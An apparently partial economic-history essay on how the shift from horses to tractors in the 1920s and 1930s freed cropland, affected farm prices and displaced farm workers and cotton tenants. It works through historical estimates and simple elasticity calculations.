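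Farmers grew 104 million acres of corn in 1918, and USDA estimated that farm horses and mules ate 20 per cent of the crop, or the produce of 20.8 million acres. Cavert put the fall in the number of animals at 28 per cent and calculated that this freed 5.8 million acres. The remaining animals would have needed 15 million acres at the old ration, and he calculated that feeding them 21 per cent less freed another 3.1 million.

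Farmers sold 26 per cent of the oat crop and kept about 10 per cent for seed, which left 64 per cent to feed to animals on the farm. Horses and mules ate 68 per cent of that, or about 44 per cent of the whole crop. For barley, Cavert assumed their share was 10 per cent.

| Crop | Acres in 1918 (millions) | Share eaten by farm horses and mules | Freed by fewer animals (millions) | Freed by smaller rations (millions) |
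|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 104 | 20% | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Oats | 44 | 44% | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Barley | 9.7 | 10% | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 11.5 | 6.2 |

Cavert estimated that the fall in animal numbers freed nearly 22 million acres, so about 10 million of those acres must have grown something other than these three grains. Hay alone could account for them, since 7.5 million fewer animals, at King's allowance of 1⅓ acres each, would free 10 million acres. Adding the 6 million acres freed by smaller rations gives 28 million, nearly 8 per cent of the 365 million acres in crops at the end of the war.

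His figures are slightly inconsistent. In the text, he gives a fall of 7.5 million animals, or 28 per cent, between 1918 and 1929. His table shows a fall from 26.5 million to 19.4 million, which is 7.1 million, or 27 per cent, and he uses the 27 per cent figure in his summary. Correcting the calculation lowers the total by a little less than a million acres, which is minor compared with the doubt about rations.

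That doubt is considerable. Minnesota farm records showed a much larger cut in grain of 42 per cent, from 5,213 pounds per horse in 1904–07 to 3,015 pounds in 1920–24. The same percentage cut across the whole country would have raised the total to 34 million acres. Cavert rejected that figure because Minnesota farmers had always fed their horses heavily and had more room to cut back. The Minnesota comparison also starts more than ten years before 1918, so some of the cut may have come too early to count. Both sets of records came from farms that worked with agricultural colleges, and Cavert thought these farms used more machinery than most.

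USDA later assumed a much smaller change. From 1920 it cut each horse's corn ration by 10 pounds a year but added 20 pounds of hay. By 1930 the land saved on corn roughly equaled the extra land needed for hay, so the ration changes freed almost no land in its estimates.

Cavert's total and USDA's therefore agree partly by accident. USDA's figure of 28 million acres covers 1915 to 1930 and includes 12 million freed by animals off farms. Cavert's covers 1918 to 1929 and seems to include little land freed by city horses, although he knew that their numbers had fallen faster. Between 1918 and 1929, USDA's 1949 table shows only 15 million acres freed on farms. USDA handled colts and city animals better, but Cavert had feeding records to support his smaller rations. A national cut in grain rations half as large as New York's would add about 3 million acres to USDA's total.

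### How many horses were left in the cities?

The census counted 2.08 million horses and mules off farms in 1920. At 4.5 acres each, they needed about 9 million acres, close to the 10 million in USDA's table. Estimates for the middle of the decade differ widely. The series that Olmstead and Rhode cite has 380,000 animals off farms in 1925, which would have needed fewer than 2 million acres. At about the same time, the news magazine Time assumed a "usual" 1.8 million horses in cities, which would have needed about 8 million acres. USDA's figure for 1925 is 4 million acres, enough for around 900,000 animals at the same rate.

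Time called its figure "usual", and it is close to the 1.7 million horses in the 1920 census, which suggests that it was an old figure still being repeated. The lowest figure is also doubtful, because Cavert expected the 1930 census to find about 750,000 horses and mules off farms, twice the other series' figure for 1925.

This uncertainty affects the timing more than the total. If Time was right, the decline of city horses freed only about 2 million acres between 1920 and 1925, instead of 6 million, and freed the rest later. By 1930, Cavert's 750,000 animals would have needed about 3 million acres, compared with USDA's figure of 2 million acres. City animals would still account for about 11 of every 27 acres freed since 1915.

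### Pasture, poor land and second crops

All these estimates leave out pasture. Farm horses and mules grazed roughly 80 million acres around 1910, and this land went mainly to dairy cows and beef cattle, most of it by 1960. If grazing had fallen in proportion to the number of animals between 1918 and 1929, about 20 million acres of pasture would have become free. But Cavert thought the remaining horses grazed more than before, so the true figure was probably lower. An acre of pasture also produces much less feed than an acre of corn or oats.

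The loss of 28 million acres of feed crops probably freed somewhat less than 28 million acres of good land for other uses, for two reasons. First, the cropland estimates assume average yields, but some horse feed, especially hay, probably grew on poor land that could not have produced an average crop of wheat or corn. Some of that land may have gone out of use. In New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which had large cities to supply with hay, total cropland fell by about a fifth between 1919 and 1930. Baker thought that the tractor and other advances had made many hilly or remote farms obsolete, and he put the country's idle cropland at 15 to 20 million acres. Second, USDA added up the acres of each crop harvested, so it counted a field twice if it bore two crops in a year.

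### What the land did next

Total harvested cropland hardly changed in the 1920s, but its uses did. The table uses Olmstead and Rhode's yearly figures to compare 1920 with 1929, the last year before the Depression reduced foreign trade.

| Use of harvested cropland | 1920 (million acres) | 1929 (million acres) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed for horses and mules | 90 | 67 | −23 |
| Exports | 60 | 44 | −16 |
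| Products for Americans | 210 | 254 | +44 |
| Total | 360 | 365 | +5 |

The land that supplied American consumers grew by 44 million acres, or 21 per cent, while the population grew by 15 per cent. The fall in land used for horse feed equaled just over half of those 44 million acres, and the fall in land used for exports equaled more than a third. USDA calculated the land for domestic use by subtracting the land for exports and horse feed from the total, so any error in the estimate for horses also affects this figure.

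Much of the freed land continued to grow feed. According to Baker, this feed went to other farm animals, whose feed increased by probably 12 per cent or more, and so reached consumers largely as milk and meat. Cheap feed from the North and West also made it harder for southern farmers to compete in meat. Over ten years, the number of hogs south of the Potomac and Ohio rivers fell to a little over half its earlier level, while it rose by 20 to 100 per cent in Iowa, Kansas and most states to their north and west.

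## How far did the freed land push farm prices down?

By the end of the 1920s, land freed from feeding horses and mules had probably made farm prices 5 to 15 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. This range comes from a simple calculation with assumed elasticities, because the Horse Association of America, Cavert, and Olmstead and Rhode all counted acres without estimating how much this lowered prices. Because the effect built up slowly, it could have held back the recovery of the later 1920s, but it explains very little of the crash of 1920–21.

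### The case for a large effect

Wayne Dinsmore, secretary of the Horse Association, argued that farmers had lost three markets to cars, trucks and tractors. An undated newspaper article, *Motor Age Cause of Farmers Loss*, lists them as the normal growth in demand for horses and mules, the normal growth in demand for hay and grain, and the higher prices farmers would have received for everything else they grew. The third loss was the most serious because it affected every farmer in the country, not just breeders and hay growers. Dinsmore reasoned that land that had fed work animals now produced food for people, while other countries were also producing more of the same foods. He assumed that each city horse had needed four acres of good corn land and each work animal on a farm two and a half.

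Dinsmore's remedy was to use horses more efficiently. He thought farmers could work more cheaply with horses than with a tractor if they used teams of five to twelve and kept them on pasture. He also thought horses still suited short city routes with frequent stops. A general return to horses would then take land out of food production.

He counted both the animals that engines had replaced and those that would have been born without engines, and supported this by comparing the number of people per horse in 1900 and in his own day. That comparison makes the loss look much larger than the actual decline. By Nourse's count, American farms had 24.0 million horses and mules in 1910, or one for every 3.8 people. At the same ratio, they would have had about 31 million in 1928, which is 11 million more than they did have, but the number had fallen by only 4 million since 1910.

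But farmers kept horses to work land, and cropland had stopped expanding. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that the 20.7 million work animals of 1923 were roughly enough to maintain the 1910 ratio of work animals to harvested cropland through 1960. So even without tractors, farmers would have had little reason to keep more horses as the population grew.

The Association was still making its case in 1934. *The Horse Again*, a newspaper report of its annual meeting, describes members attributing the farm crisis "partly" to the decline in the number of horses, which they thought had shifted about 40 million acres to surplus crops. USDA's series gives about 34 million acres between 1915 and 1933, so their figure was roughly right, though somewhat high.

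Some farm leaders agreed. Howard, president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, advised farmers to use more horses and fewer tractors. He argued that they would save on gasoline and that feeding grain at home would improve the market for the surplus. A newspaper editorial, *Farmers Would Make a Mistake*, replied that nothing could harm American agriculture more than turning away from machinery.

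An individual farmer also had little reason to follow Howard's advice. A farmer who kept six extra horses to support the price of oats would pay for all of their feed, while the benefit would be spread across every grower in the country and be too small to notice. Cavert described the same conflict in Minnesota, where the number of tractors rose by 78 per cent between 1920 and 1925 even though horses were hard to sell and corn, oats and hay were very cheap. Cavert took this as a sign that the tractor met a real need for many individuals, although it was adding to the surplus for farmers as a whole.

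Economists made more cautious claims than Dinsmore. Cavert concluded that the loss of feed demand had contributed more to the farm depression than people generally realized, and expected it to continue for several years. Willford King also wrote on the subject in "The Gasoline Engine and the Farmer's Income" (1929), from which Cavert takes an estimate of land but none of prices. Pettet's "The Farm Horse" (1933), an 84-page study for the Census Bureau's *1930 Census of Agriculture*, examined the causes and effects of the fall in the number of work animals.

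Olmstead and Rhode (2001) judge that the change in land use "almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices". The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but they do not estimate its size. They count the pasture that horses had grazed as part of this change, and note that tractors could also raise yields by letting farmers plow and harvest at the right time. They think the change in land use contributed to the upheavals of the interwar years and to the pressure for government farm programs.

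### A rough calculation

The effect on prices depends on how much land became free and how strongly buyers and farmers respond to prices. About 28 million acres became free between 1915 and 1930. Roughly 275 million acres of cropland were already growing things other than horse feed, so the freed land as a percentage of that cropland, *s*, is about 10 per cent.

Suppose each freed acre produces as much as an average acre. At the old price, farmers would then supply 10 per cent more than people want to buy, so the price has to fall. As it falls, buyers take more and farmers produce less. It stops falling when these two responses together have absorbed the extra 10 per cent:

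price change = −*s* ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

With a demand elasticity of 0.3 and a supply elasticity of 0.2, the price falls by 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20 per cent. Buyers buy 6 per cent more, and farmers cut output by the other 4 per cent.

Exports make demand more elastic, because a foreign buyer can switch from Canadian to American wheat when the American price falls. If total demand has an elasticity of 1.0, the price falls by only 10 ÷ 1.2, or about 8 per cent. But the United States exported only about one-eighth of its farm production. With a home elasticity of 0.3, the total elasticity reaches 1.0 only if the foreign elasticity is about 6 (⅞ × 0.3 + ⅛ × 6 ≈ 1.0). A foreign elasticity of 2 gives a total of about 0.5.

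The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. The elasticities are illustrations, not estimates from the period.

| Assumption | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Change in farm prices | Change in farm receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response from all buyers | 0.3 | 0.2 | −20% | −15% |
| Moderate response from foreign buyers | 0.5 | 0.2 | −14% | −8% |
| Strong response from foreign buyers | 1.0 | 0.2 | −8% | −1% |
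| Weak response from buyers, but farmers have years to adjust | 0.3 | 0.5 | −13% | −9% |
| Weak response from buyers, and a quarter of the freed land adds nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 | −15% | −11% |

The last two rows are included because the land became free over fifteen years and some of it was poor. Farmers can do little about a low price in one season, but over ten years they may reduce their acreage or leave farming. If a quarter of the freed land was idle or too poor to matter, *s* falls to 7.5 per cent. If foreign buyers also responded strongly and farmers had time to adjust, prices would fall by only 5 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent would require buyers and farmers to respond weakly and every freed acre to be put to good use, so a fall of 5 to 15 per cent seems more likely.

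The formula also treats all farm products as one good. An animal eats far more food than it yields, so freed land that kept growing feed, but for cattle and hogs, added less to the food supply than the same land planted with wheat. But the calculation also leaves out the pasture that became available to cattle.

The formula's largest omission is population growth. It compares prices with and without the freed land at the same date, so it does not predict whether prices will rise or fall over time. Between 1920 and 1929, cropland not used for horse feed increased by about 10 per cent, more slowly than the population. If nothing else had changed, farm prices should have risen even with the extra land.

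Output per person did not rise much either. King's *Facts Bearing On Agricultural Income* (1930) measured farm output at average 1909–13 prices, leaving out crops that farmers fed to their own livestock. Output per American averaged 9 per cent less in 1917–25 than in 1909–16, and barely changed between 1920 ($56.22) and 1928 ($56.60). The freed land therefore helped farmers keep up with a growing population, but did not give each American much more to eat. It could still have lowered prices, because food would have been scarcer and more expensive without it. But a surplus in the 1920s also required weaker demand, caused by something else such as the loss of export markets.

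### Did prices fall when the land became free?

Farm prices crashed far too suddenly in 1920–21 for the decline in horses to have been the main cause. By Nourse's count, the number of horses and mules on farms fell by only about 2 per cent in each of those years.

The table compares the calculated effect of the freed land on prices in each period with the actual change in prices. The smaller effect assumes a demand elasticity of 1.0 and the larger one 0.3, both with a supply elasticity of 0.2. The acreage comes from USDA's series. Where a period is shorter than the ones reported earlier for that series, the acreage is based on average yearly rates. Prices up to 1925 are from Nourse, and later prices are from the USDA chart book *Farm Family Living*.

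| Period | Acres freed (millions) | Calculated effect on farm prices | Actual change in farm prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–20 | 3 | −1% to −2% | +105% |
| 1920–21 | 2 | −1% to −2% | −43% |
| 1921–25 | 10 | −3% to −7% | +27% |
| 1925–29 | 11 | −3% to −8% | −6% |
| 1929–32 | 6 | −2% to −4% | −55% |

The calculated effect of the freed land is about as large as the change in prices only in 1925–29. In the two collapses it is less than a tenth of the actual fall, and from 1921 to 1925 prices rose while farmers freed another 10 million acres from growing horse feed. The estimates that Cavert collected from Warren and Pearson, Baker and King all appeared between 1926 and 1929, when prices were drifting down and a slow, steady cause would have seemed most convincing.

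Dinsmore could have replied that the freed land prevented a full recovery, even if it did not cause the crash. The farm terms of trade, which stood at 95 in 1929, provide a rough check. By then about 26 million acres had been freed, which would have lowered prices by 8 per cent using one set of elasticities and 19 per cent using the other. Without that fall in prices, the terms of trade would have been about 103 on the smaller estimate and 117 on the larger.

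A ratio of 103 would mean that farmers had fully regained their prewar position, so even the smaller effect would explain the remaining gap. A ratio of 117 would put farmers in 1929 in almost the same position as in 1917, when Nourse's ratio was 118 and Europe was at war. That is hard to believe for a period of weak foreign demand, which is another reason to doubt the 20 per cent figure.

### Hay, grain and milk

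If the loss of the horse was the main problem, prices should have fallen most for the crops that horses ate. Hay and oat prices should have fallen furthest, followed by the price of corn, which farmers could also feed to hogs and cattle. Prices of dairy products, fruit and cotton should have fallen less.

King's figures for the amount of hay sold show this pattern clearly. They are in millions of dollars at 1909–13 prices, so they change only when the quantity changes.

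| Product | Average, 1909–13 | Average, 1924–28 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay | 149 | 75 | −50% |
| Grain | 1,176 | 1,074 | −9% |
| Cotton | 877 | 966 | +10% |
| Fruit | 207 | 240 | +16% |
| Animal products | 2,432 | 3,097 | +27% |

The hay figures cover only hay eaten by animals off the farm. King calls them approximations because nobody had counted those animals reliably, and he attributes the drop in hay to the shrinking number of city horses. The grain figures, which cover grain for export, milling, brewing and similar uses, also fell. That fits Baker's account of freed land growing feed for other animals.

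The lost hay sales came to about $74 million a year at prewar prices, or 1.3 per cent of prewar farm output. That is too little to explain a national slump by itself, though the loss could ruin a farmer who grew hay for a city.

Cavert reports that horse feeds were very cheap in the 1920s, but does not compare their prices with those of other crops. King's data on farm receipts allow a broader comparison, because dividing what farmers received for a group of products by the value of the same output at 1909–13 prices gives a rough price index for the group.

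On this measure, prices in 1926–28 averaged about 47 per cent above their prewar level for crops that people used or that farmers sold off the farm, and about 50 per cent above it for milk, eggs and meat. In 1925 the figures had been 79 per cent for the crops and 52 per cent for the animal products. King's receipts and output do not cover exactly the same products, but for each group they agree to within 1 per cent in the prewar years.

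Crops as a whole did about as well as animal products, but this is only weak evidence against the lost-feed explanation. Cotton, fruit and wheat make up most of the crop group, so a fall in the price of oats or hay would hardly show. A proper test would use yearly prices for each crop.

Even with those prices, a similar fall for oats and hogs would not prove that the decline in horses was unimportant, because farmers could respond to cheap oats or corn by raising more hogs and cows until meat and milk became cheaper too. Nourse saw this happening in American pork exports, which in the late 1920s were less than 40 per cent of their wartime peak but still slightly above the level just before the war. He attributed this partly to corn being plentiful when there were fewer horses to eat it.

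Cheap feed also helped some farmers at the expense of others. According to King, farmers bought about $615 million of feed from other industries in 1928, and a dairy farmer who bought oats gained what the grower lost. Receipts from dairy products doubled between 1909–13 and 1924–28, while total farm receipts rose about 71 per cent. Growing demand for milk in the cities would also have raised dairy receipts, so cheap feed was probably only part of the reason.

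### Gross savings and net savings

Olmstead and Rhode point out that the freed land overstates what farmers gained by giving up horses, because it doesn't account for the cost of fuel and everything else they had to buy from outside agriculture to run their machines.

This correction matters for farmers' incomes but not for the price calculation. Market prices depend on how much food farmers bring to market, whatever it cost them to produce. A farmer could lose both by receiving less for each bushel and by paying cash for tractor power instead of growing feed for his horses.

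King's accounts give a rough idea of the new costs. Farmers spent $297 million on tools, implements and the business use of cars in 1913, or 4.6 per cent of their receipts, and $890 million in 1928, or 8.5 per cent. Spending on harness and saddles fell only from $57 million to $37 million. King warns that none of these amounts is precise, and they cover much besides replacing horses. But an extra 4 per cent of receipts is a substantial cost to set against the benefit of the freed land, which added about 10 per cent to the area growing other products.

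The burden did not keep growing as tractors spread. Olmstead and Rhode report that farmers spent about $2.2 billion on tractors in 1955, half of it on fuel and lubrication. This was about 6 per cent of their production and living expenses, which Olmstead and Rhode consider a modest price for the extra freedom and productivity.

Some of the money spent on engines and gasoline came back to farmers, because the workers who produced them bought food. Nourse thought this made up for little of the lost market, since those workers spent most of their wages on other things.

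However, most farm families were not poorer than before the war. King estimated the average farm family's income at $583 in 1913, $876 in 1918, $451 in 1921 and $658 in 1927, all at 1913 prices. These figures exclude changes in land values. Output per farmer was 18 per cent higher in 1928 than in 1913, so a typical farmer had more to sell when prices were disappointing. King rejected the common claim that farmers were poorer than before 1914, but agreed that they had not received their share of the country's growing income.

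### How consumers gained while farmers lost

Replacing horses could make the country richer and still reduce farmers' receipts. Suppose consumers buy 100 units of food at $1 each, and the freed land lowers the price to 80 cents. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, they would buy 106 units, and farmers' receipts would fall from $100 to $84.80. Consumers would save $20 on the first 100 units and gain about 60 cents in benefit, beyond what they pay, from the extra six.

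Farmers receive $15.20 less. The country as a whole gains about $5.40 before paying for the machines, but consumers gain more than that because lower prices also transfer income from farmers to them. Farmers with no share in the extra output lose the most.

Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, estimate how much poorer the United States would have been in 1954 if farmers had still used the power technology of 1910. They count the labor saved in the fields and the land and labor no longer needed to raise animal feed, and subtract the cost of fuel. They also replace the value of tractors and other machines with that of horses and mules. They leave out improvements in seed, fertilizer and irrigation.

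Steckel and White put the figure at $29.2 billion, or 8 per cent of the country's gross national product in 1954. They argue that the extra output mainly pushed farm prices down, because people wanted little more food when it became cheaper or when their incomes rose. Consumers could then spend more on other goods. Agriculture looked like a slow-growing industry in national accounts partly because its extra output had made its products cheap.

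Their estimate cannot show how large the gain was in the 1920s. By 1954 farmers had replaced most of their horses, and millions of people who had left the land had found other work. Much of the 8 per cent comes from saving labor, whereas the price calculation above covers only land. The two results fit the same account of who gained and who lost, but a large national benefit in the 1950s does not prove that prices fell much thirty years earlier.

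### What data could settle the question?

County records could show how much the loss of city horses hurt the farmers who grew their feed. A researcher could compare counties that sold much of their hay and oats to cities in 1910 with similar counties that fed these crops to their own cattle. If lost horse demand mattered, hay prices, land values and farm incomes should have fallen more in the first group, and earlier near cities where trucks replaced horses early. Hay suits this test because it is bulky and expensive to ship, so its price depended heavily on local buyers.

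Tractors are harder to study in this way because, as Olmstead and Rhode showed, their spread helped make feed cheap, which in turn slowed tractor sales. Comparing counties with many tractors to counties with few would mix the two effects. The delay that Gross found between wheat counties and corn counties could help separate them, because it came largely from the design of the machines and had little to do with the price of oats in a particular county.

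Comparing counties would still miss the main effect, which was national. When extra corn or hogs lowered the market price, a farmer in Georgia received less even if nobody nearby had sold a horse. Measuring this effect requires supply and demand elasticities for each product, and an estimate of how far cheap corn lowered the price of pork or milk.

Researchers could use changes in the weather to estimate demand. King notes that crop output varies greatly with rainfall and that farm prices depend very largely on the size of the year's harvest. A drought reduces the oat crop without making people or animals want fewer oats, so the price changes after good and bad harvests show how strongly buyers respond to price. With yearly prices for each crop and better data on what horses ate, a researcher could replace the assumed elasticities with measured ones and estimate separately how far the freed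 land lowered the prices of oats, hay, corn and meat.

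## Did tractors push people off the land before 1940?

Tractors probably pushed few people off American farms in the 1920s and more in the 1930s, when people who lost farm work had nowhere better to go. Farms lost about six million people to the cities in the 1920s, but births on farms exceeded deaths by about five million, so the farm population fell by only about one million. Migration to the cities slowed sharply in the Depression and reversed for a few years. Southern landlords removed many cotton tenants in the 1930s, but government payments for planting less cotton seem to have caused more of these removals than tractors did.

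### Labor saved and workers displaced

A machine saves labor when the same work takes fewer hours. It displaces a worker only if someone loses a job or a farm as a result. A farmer who can plow in half the time may dismiss his hired man, but he may also rent more land, raise more hogs or work shorter days.

The usual estimate of the labor tractors saved comes from the USDA study *Progress of Farm Mechanization* (Cooper, Barton and Brodell 1947). As Olmstead and Rhode report it, tractors in 1944 saved about 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of caring for horses and mules, compared with 1917–21. The total of 1.7 billion hours was about 8 per cent of all the labor farms needed in 1944. It equals 850,000 full-time workers at 2,000 hours a year, which is close to the 1,977 hours the average farm worker put in during 1944, an unusually busy year.

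But 1944 is too late for judging the years before 1940, because the share of farms with a tractor rose from 23 per cent in 1940 to 34 per cent in 1945. Hopkins (1941), in *Changing Technology and Employment in Agriculture*, estimated the hours of labor saved in 1938 as part of a federal study of farm jobs. He allowed 50 hours of care a year for each work horse that engines had replaced, and added the time saved on colts and on horses that now worked less. He credited tractors with about 370 million of these hours and cars and trucks with the rest. Tractors also saved 195 million hours in the fields.

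For the years after 1944, Olmstead and Rhode calculated that growing the main field crops of 1959 with 1944 methods would have taken 3.67 billion more hours of labor than farmers used, including 1.55 billion for work before the harvest. To be cautious, they attributed three-quarters of the saving before harvest to tractors and none of the saving at harvest, when combines and other new machines did much of the work. They then added the time no longer spent on animals and combined the result with USDA's figure for 1944.

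| Year | Hours saved in the fields (millions) | Hours saved on animals (millions) | Equivalent in full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 (Hopkins) | 195 | 370 | 280,000 |
| 1944 (USDA) | 940 | 760 | 850,000 |
| 1960 (Olmstead and Rhode) | 2,100 | 1,340 | 1,720,000 |

The table uses a 2,000-hour working year throughout. The saving in the fields is almost five times as large in 1944 as in 1938. Six more years of tractor sales can hardly explain that increase, so the two estimates must also have been made by different methods. Even so, half of the saving up to 1960 came after 1944. The 1.72 million workers equal about 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. A less cautious calculation by Olmstead and Rhode, which credits tractors with some of the harvest savings, would raise the share to about 35 per cent.

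Hopkins doubted that the hours saved meant an equal loss of jobs. He estimated that tractors, cars and trucks saved 1.3 billion hours of labor a year, including the labor of growing horse feed. That equaled 440,000 workers at 3,000 hours each, but he thought the real reduction was "probably much smaller". Much of the work of caring for horses fell in winter, when farm families had time to spare, and most of the labor that had gone into horse feed moved to other crops. Hopkins also estimated that making, repairing and fueling the country's tractors took 345 million hours a year, so work in factories and oil fields replaced some of the lost farm work.

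### Farm births and city jobs in the 1920s

Hopkins's figures show how many people farms would have gained from births alone and how many they lost to the cities.

| Period | Births minus deaths on farms (millions) | Net movement from farms (millions) | Change in farm population (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–24 | 2.86 | 3.19 | −0.33 |
| 1925–29 | 2.15 | 2.80 | −0.65 |
| 1930–34 | 1.96 | 1.12 | +0.84 |

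In the 1920s, about 600,000 more people left farms each year than moved to them. Farms had long produced more people than they could employ, because births exceeded deaths there at about twice the urban rate. The net movement off farms was also larger in the first half of the decade, when there were fewer tractors.

Even if tractors had displaced 850,000 workers by 1930, USDA's estimate for 1944, they would explain less than half of the decade's movement off the land. Farming supported about 2.8 people per worker in 1930, so those workers and their families would have numbered 2.4 million. Hopkins's lower estimate for 1938 gives about 800,000 people at the same ratio.

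The number of men working in agriculture hardly changed either, going from 9.58 million in the 1920 census to 9.56 million in the 1930 census. The 1920 count took place in January and the 1930 count in April, when farms were hiring, so the true fall was probably larger. The number of farms fell by about 2 per cent over the decade and then rose to 6.8 million in 1935, the highest level in Hopkins's table.

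The number of farms and farm workers fell most after 1940. Olmstead and Rhode's figures imply that by 1960 there were only about 3.9 million farms and 7.1 million farm workers, roughly half as many workers as in 1910. Tractors spread quickly during and after the Second World War, and people leaving the land could usually find other work.

### Why a tractor had different effects in the Depression

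Suppose a farmer works his land with two grown sons and a hired man, and a tractor saves one man's labor. In 1926 a son could look for a factory job, where a week's pay was more than half a hired man's monthly wage. The farm would produce as much as before, and the son would earn more. In 1932 he would probably stay home, and his father would dismiss the hired man. The tractor saves the same hours in both years, but in 1932 it leaves someone without work.

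Factory pay was higher relative to farm pay in the early 1930s than in the 1920s, because farm wages fell further. That alone would have given people more reason to leave farms, but 10 to 12 million people in the cities had no job, so few farm workers could hope to earn a factory wage. Hopkins described the people who would normally have left as "backed up on farms".

Some people also moved back to farms. The farm population fell from 32 million at the start of the 1920s to 30.5 million in 1927, then rose by 2 million between 1930 and 1933, according to the series used in Boone and Wilse-Samson's *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration* (2023). More people moved to farms than left them from 1931 to 1933. Hopkins's count shows a smaller rise, perhaps partly because it leaves out small places whose owners worked elsewhere for most of the year.

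#### Comparing flat and hilly counties

Boone and Wilse-Samson tested whether people left mechanized farming areas during the Depression. They compared counties by the slope of their land rather than by their number of tractors, because a prosperous county might both buy tractors and attract people. Tractors and other large machines work better on flat ground, and the slope was there long before the Depression.

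They linked the records of 9.3 million men in the 1930 and 1940 censuses, using names, ages and states of birth. The 1940 census also asked where people had lived in 1935, which showed who had moved during the worst years. As a check, they used the 1935 farm census, which counted farms with residents who had not lived on a farm five years earlier.

They compared about 2,100 rural counties with others in the same state and found that people moved toward hillier counties. In a county whose average slope was 10 percentage points steeper than another's, the farm population grew by about 5 per cent more between 1930 and 1935, and the share of farms that took in someone from a town or city was 1.5 percentage points higher. Farm residents in flat counties were more likely to leave their county but no more likely to leave farming. Many of those who left must therefore have moved to farms elsewhere.

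The newcomers do not seem to have come for jobs. Farmers in hilly counties grew more vegetables for their own use than those in flatter counties, but they did not hire more workers. By 1937 the hilly counties also had higher unemployment. Boone and Wilse-Samson conclude that poor land served as a kind of insurance because people could find shelter and grow food there. Their results fit a model by Joseph Stiglitz and co-authors in which labor trapped in farming prolongs a slump.

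Between 1860 and 1940, hilly counties gained population relative to flat ones only in the 1930s, and their farm population did so only in the first half of that decade. There was no such gain in the 1920s, although farmers bought hundreds of thousands of tractors in those years. This is the best evidence that the effect of machinery depended on the state of the wider economy.

Boone and Wilse-Samson acknowledge most of the limits of this comparison. Flat counties also had larger farms, more hired workers and more tenants, and they sold more of what they grew, so the fall in crop prices may have hit them harder. The results therefore describe mechanized commercial farming as a whole, not the effect of one more tractor. The linked records leave out women, and perhaps a fifth of the matches join two different men, which makes migration look more common than it was. Accounting for New Deal farm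 payments makes one of the estimated effects considerably smaller. A comparison between counties also cannot show how many people machines displaced nationwide.

### Cotton tenants and acreage payments

Black men were more likely than white men to move to farms. In the linked records, 18.7 per cent of Black men who did not live on a farm in 1930 had moved to one by 1935, compared with 8.3 per cent of white men. Two-thirds of the Black men who moved from elsewhere in the country to a farm went to the South, where many tenants were about to lose their places.

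*The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* (Fligstein 1983) describes what tenants stood to lose. A sharecropper typically worked 20 to 30 acres with the landlord's mules and tools, under close supervision, and kept half the crop. A share tenant used his own mules and tools, worked unsupervised and kept two-thirds or three-quarters. In the 1920s the South lost about 248,000 farm owners, mainly because of debt. Between 1930 and 1950 it lost about 729,000 tenants, roughly half of both the white and the Black tenants. The loss of tenants hit Black families hardest, because about four in five Black farmers were tenants, compared with about half of white farmers.

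#### Why landlords had kept their tenants

People still picked cotton by hand, so a landlord who plowed by tractor had to keep his sharecroppers for the harvest anyway and saved little. He could not rely on day laborers, who might leave at harvest if someone else offered more. Sharecroppers signed up for a whole year and would lose their share of the crop if they left early.

In *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, Whatley (1985) argues that these contracts discouraged landlords from mechanizing only part of the work. His evidence is that in 1930 tractors were most common in places with many farms above about 260 acres, and that places with more share tenancy had fewer farms of that size. He also argues that plantation owners used tractors mainly on the land they worked with wage labor.

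The contracts also delayed the invention of a mechanical picker, according to *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization* (Whatley, 1987). Low wages then reduced the need for one. Picking a bale by hand cost $16.29 at the wages of 1925–30, but only $7.29 at the average wage of the 1930s.

#### Payments or tractors?

By 1932 cotton had fallen to 6 cents a pound. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 offered farmers money to plant less cotton. A landlord who planted less needed fewer tenants, and if he replaced a sharecropper with a hired worker, he did not have to share the government's payment. The contracts required landlords to keep their tenants, but many did not.

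*Labor for the Picking* (Whatley, 1983) argues that the payments and the Depression together let landlords use tractors in spring without keeping families all year. The payments made it more profitable to control land without tenants, and unemployment meant that landlords could count on finding pickers in the fall.

The most direct evidence comes from *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South* (Depew, Fishback and Rhode, 2013), which found that the cotton program played a significant part in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, as well as Black tenants who managed their own plots. *An American Dilemma* (Myrdal, 1944) had reached a similar conclusion from the timing, since Black tenancy fell much less before 1935 than afterward. Myrdal also thought that machines had not yet been important in growing cotton.

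The small number of farms with tractors is misleading evidence for Myrdal's view. Only 3.6 per cent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor in 1940, but Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors provided 31 per cent of farm horsepower there. A few large landowners held much of this power and could use a tractor on land that several tenant families had worked.

The economist Lee Alston gives tractors a larger role. As Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen summarize his argument in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (2005), tractors made hired workers easier to supervise, so landlords had less reason to use sharecropping. He also argues that landlords did not need to evict a tenant to get his part of the government payment, because they could reduce his share of the crop or charge him for using a tractor. Tenants had so few alternatives in the Depression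 that most would have had to accept. Plantation records from one Arkansas county fit this view. Between 1930 and 1937, sharecroppers there tended to remain sharecroppers, tenants tended to move down to sharecropping, and some wage workers moved up to it.

Fligstein argues that landlords used the payments to buy tractors and then removed their tenants. Fishback and his co-authors found some support for this across American counties. Counties with more federal farm loans and relief spending adopted tractors faster, but the evidence for a similar link with acreage payments was weaker. Landlords therefore may not have needed tractors to respond to the payments, since planting less cotton was enough to make some tenants unnecessary.

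The payments probably caused more of the evictions of the 1930s than tractors did, although nobody has separated the two effects precisely. Landlords could take the money without evicting anyone, as Alston argued, but Depew, Fishback and Rhode's results suggest that many of them evicted tenants anyway. Millions more people left cotton growing after the Second World War, when mechanical pickers arrived. Grove and Heinicke, in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, found that higher wages outside farming, machines, farm programs and falling cotton prices all contributed to the loss of picking jobs between 1949 and 1964.

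### How tractors led to larger farms

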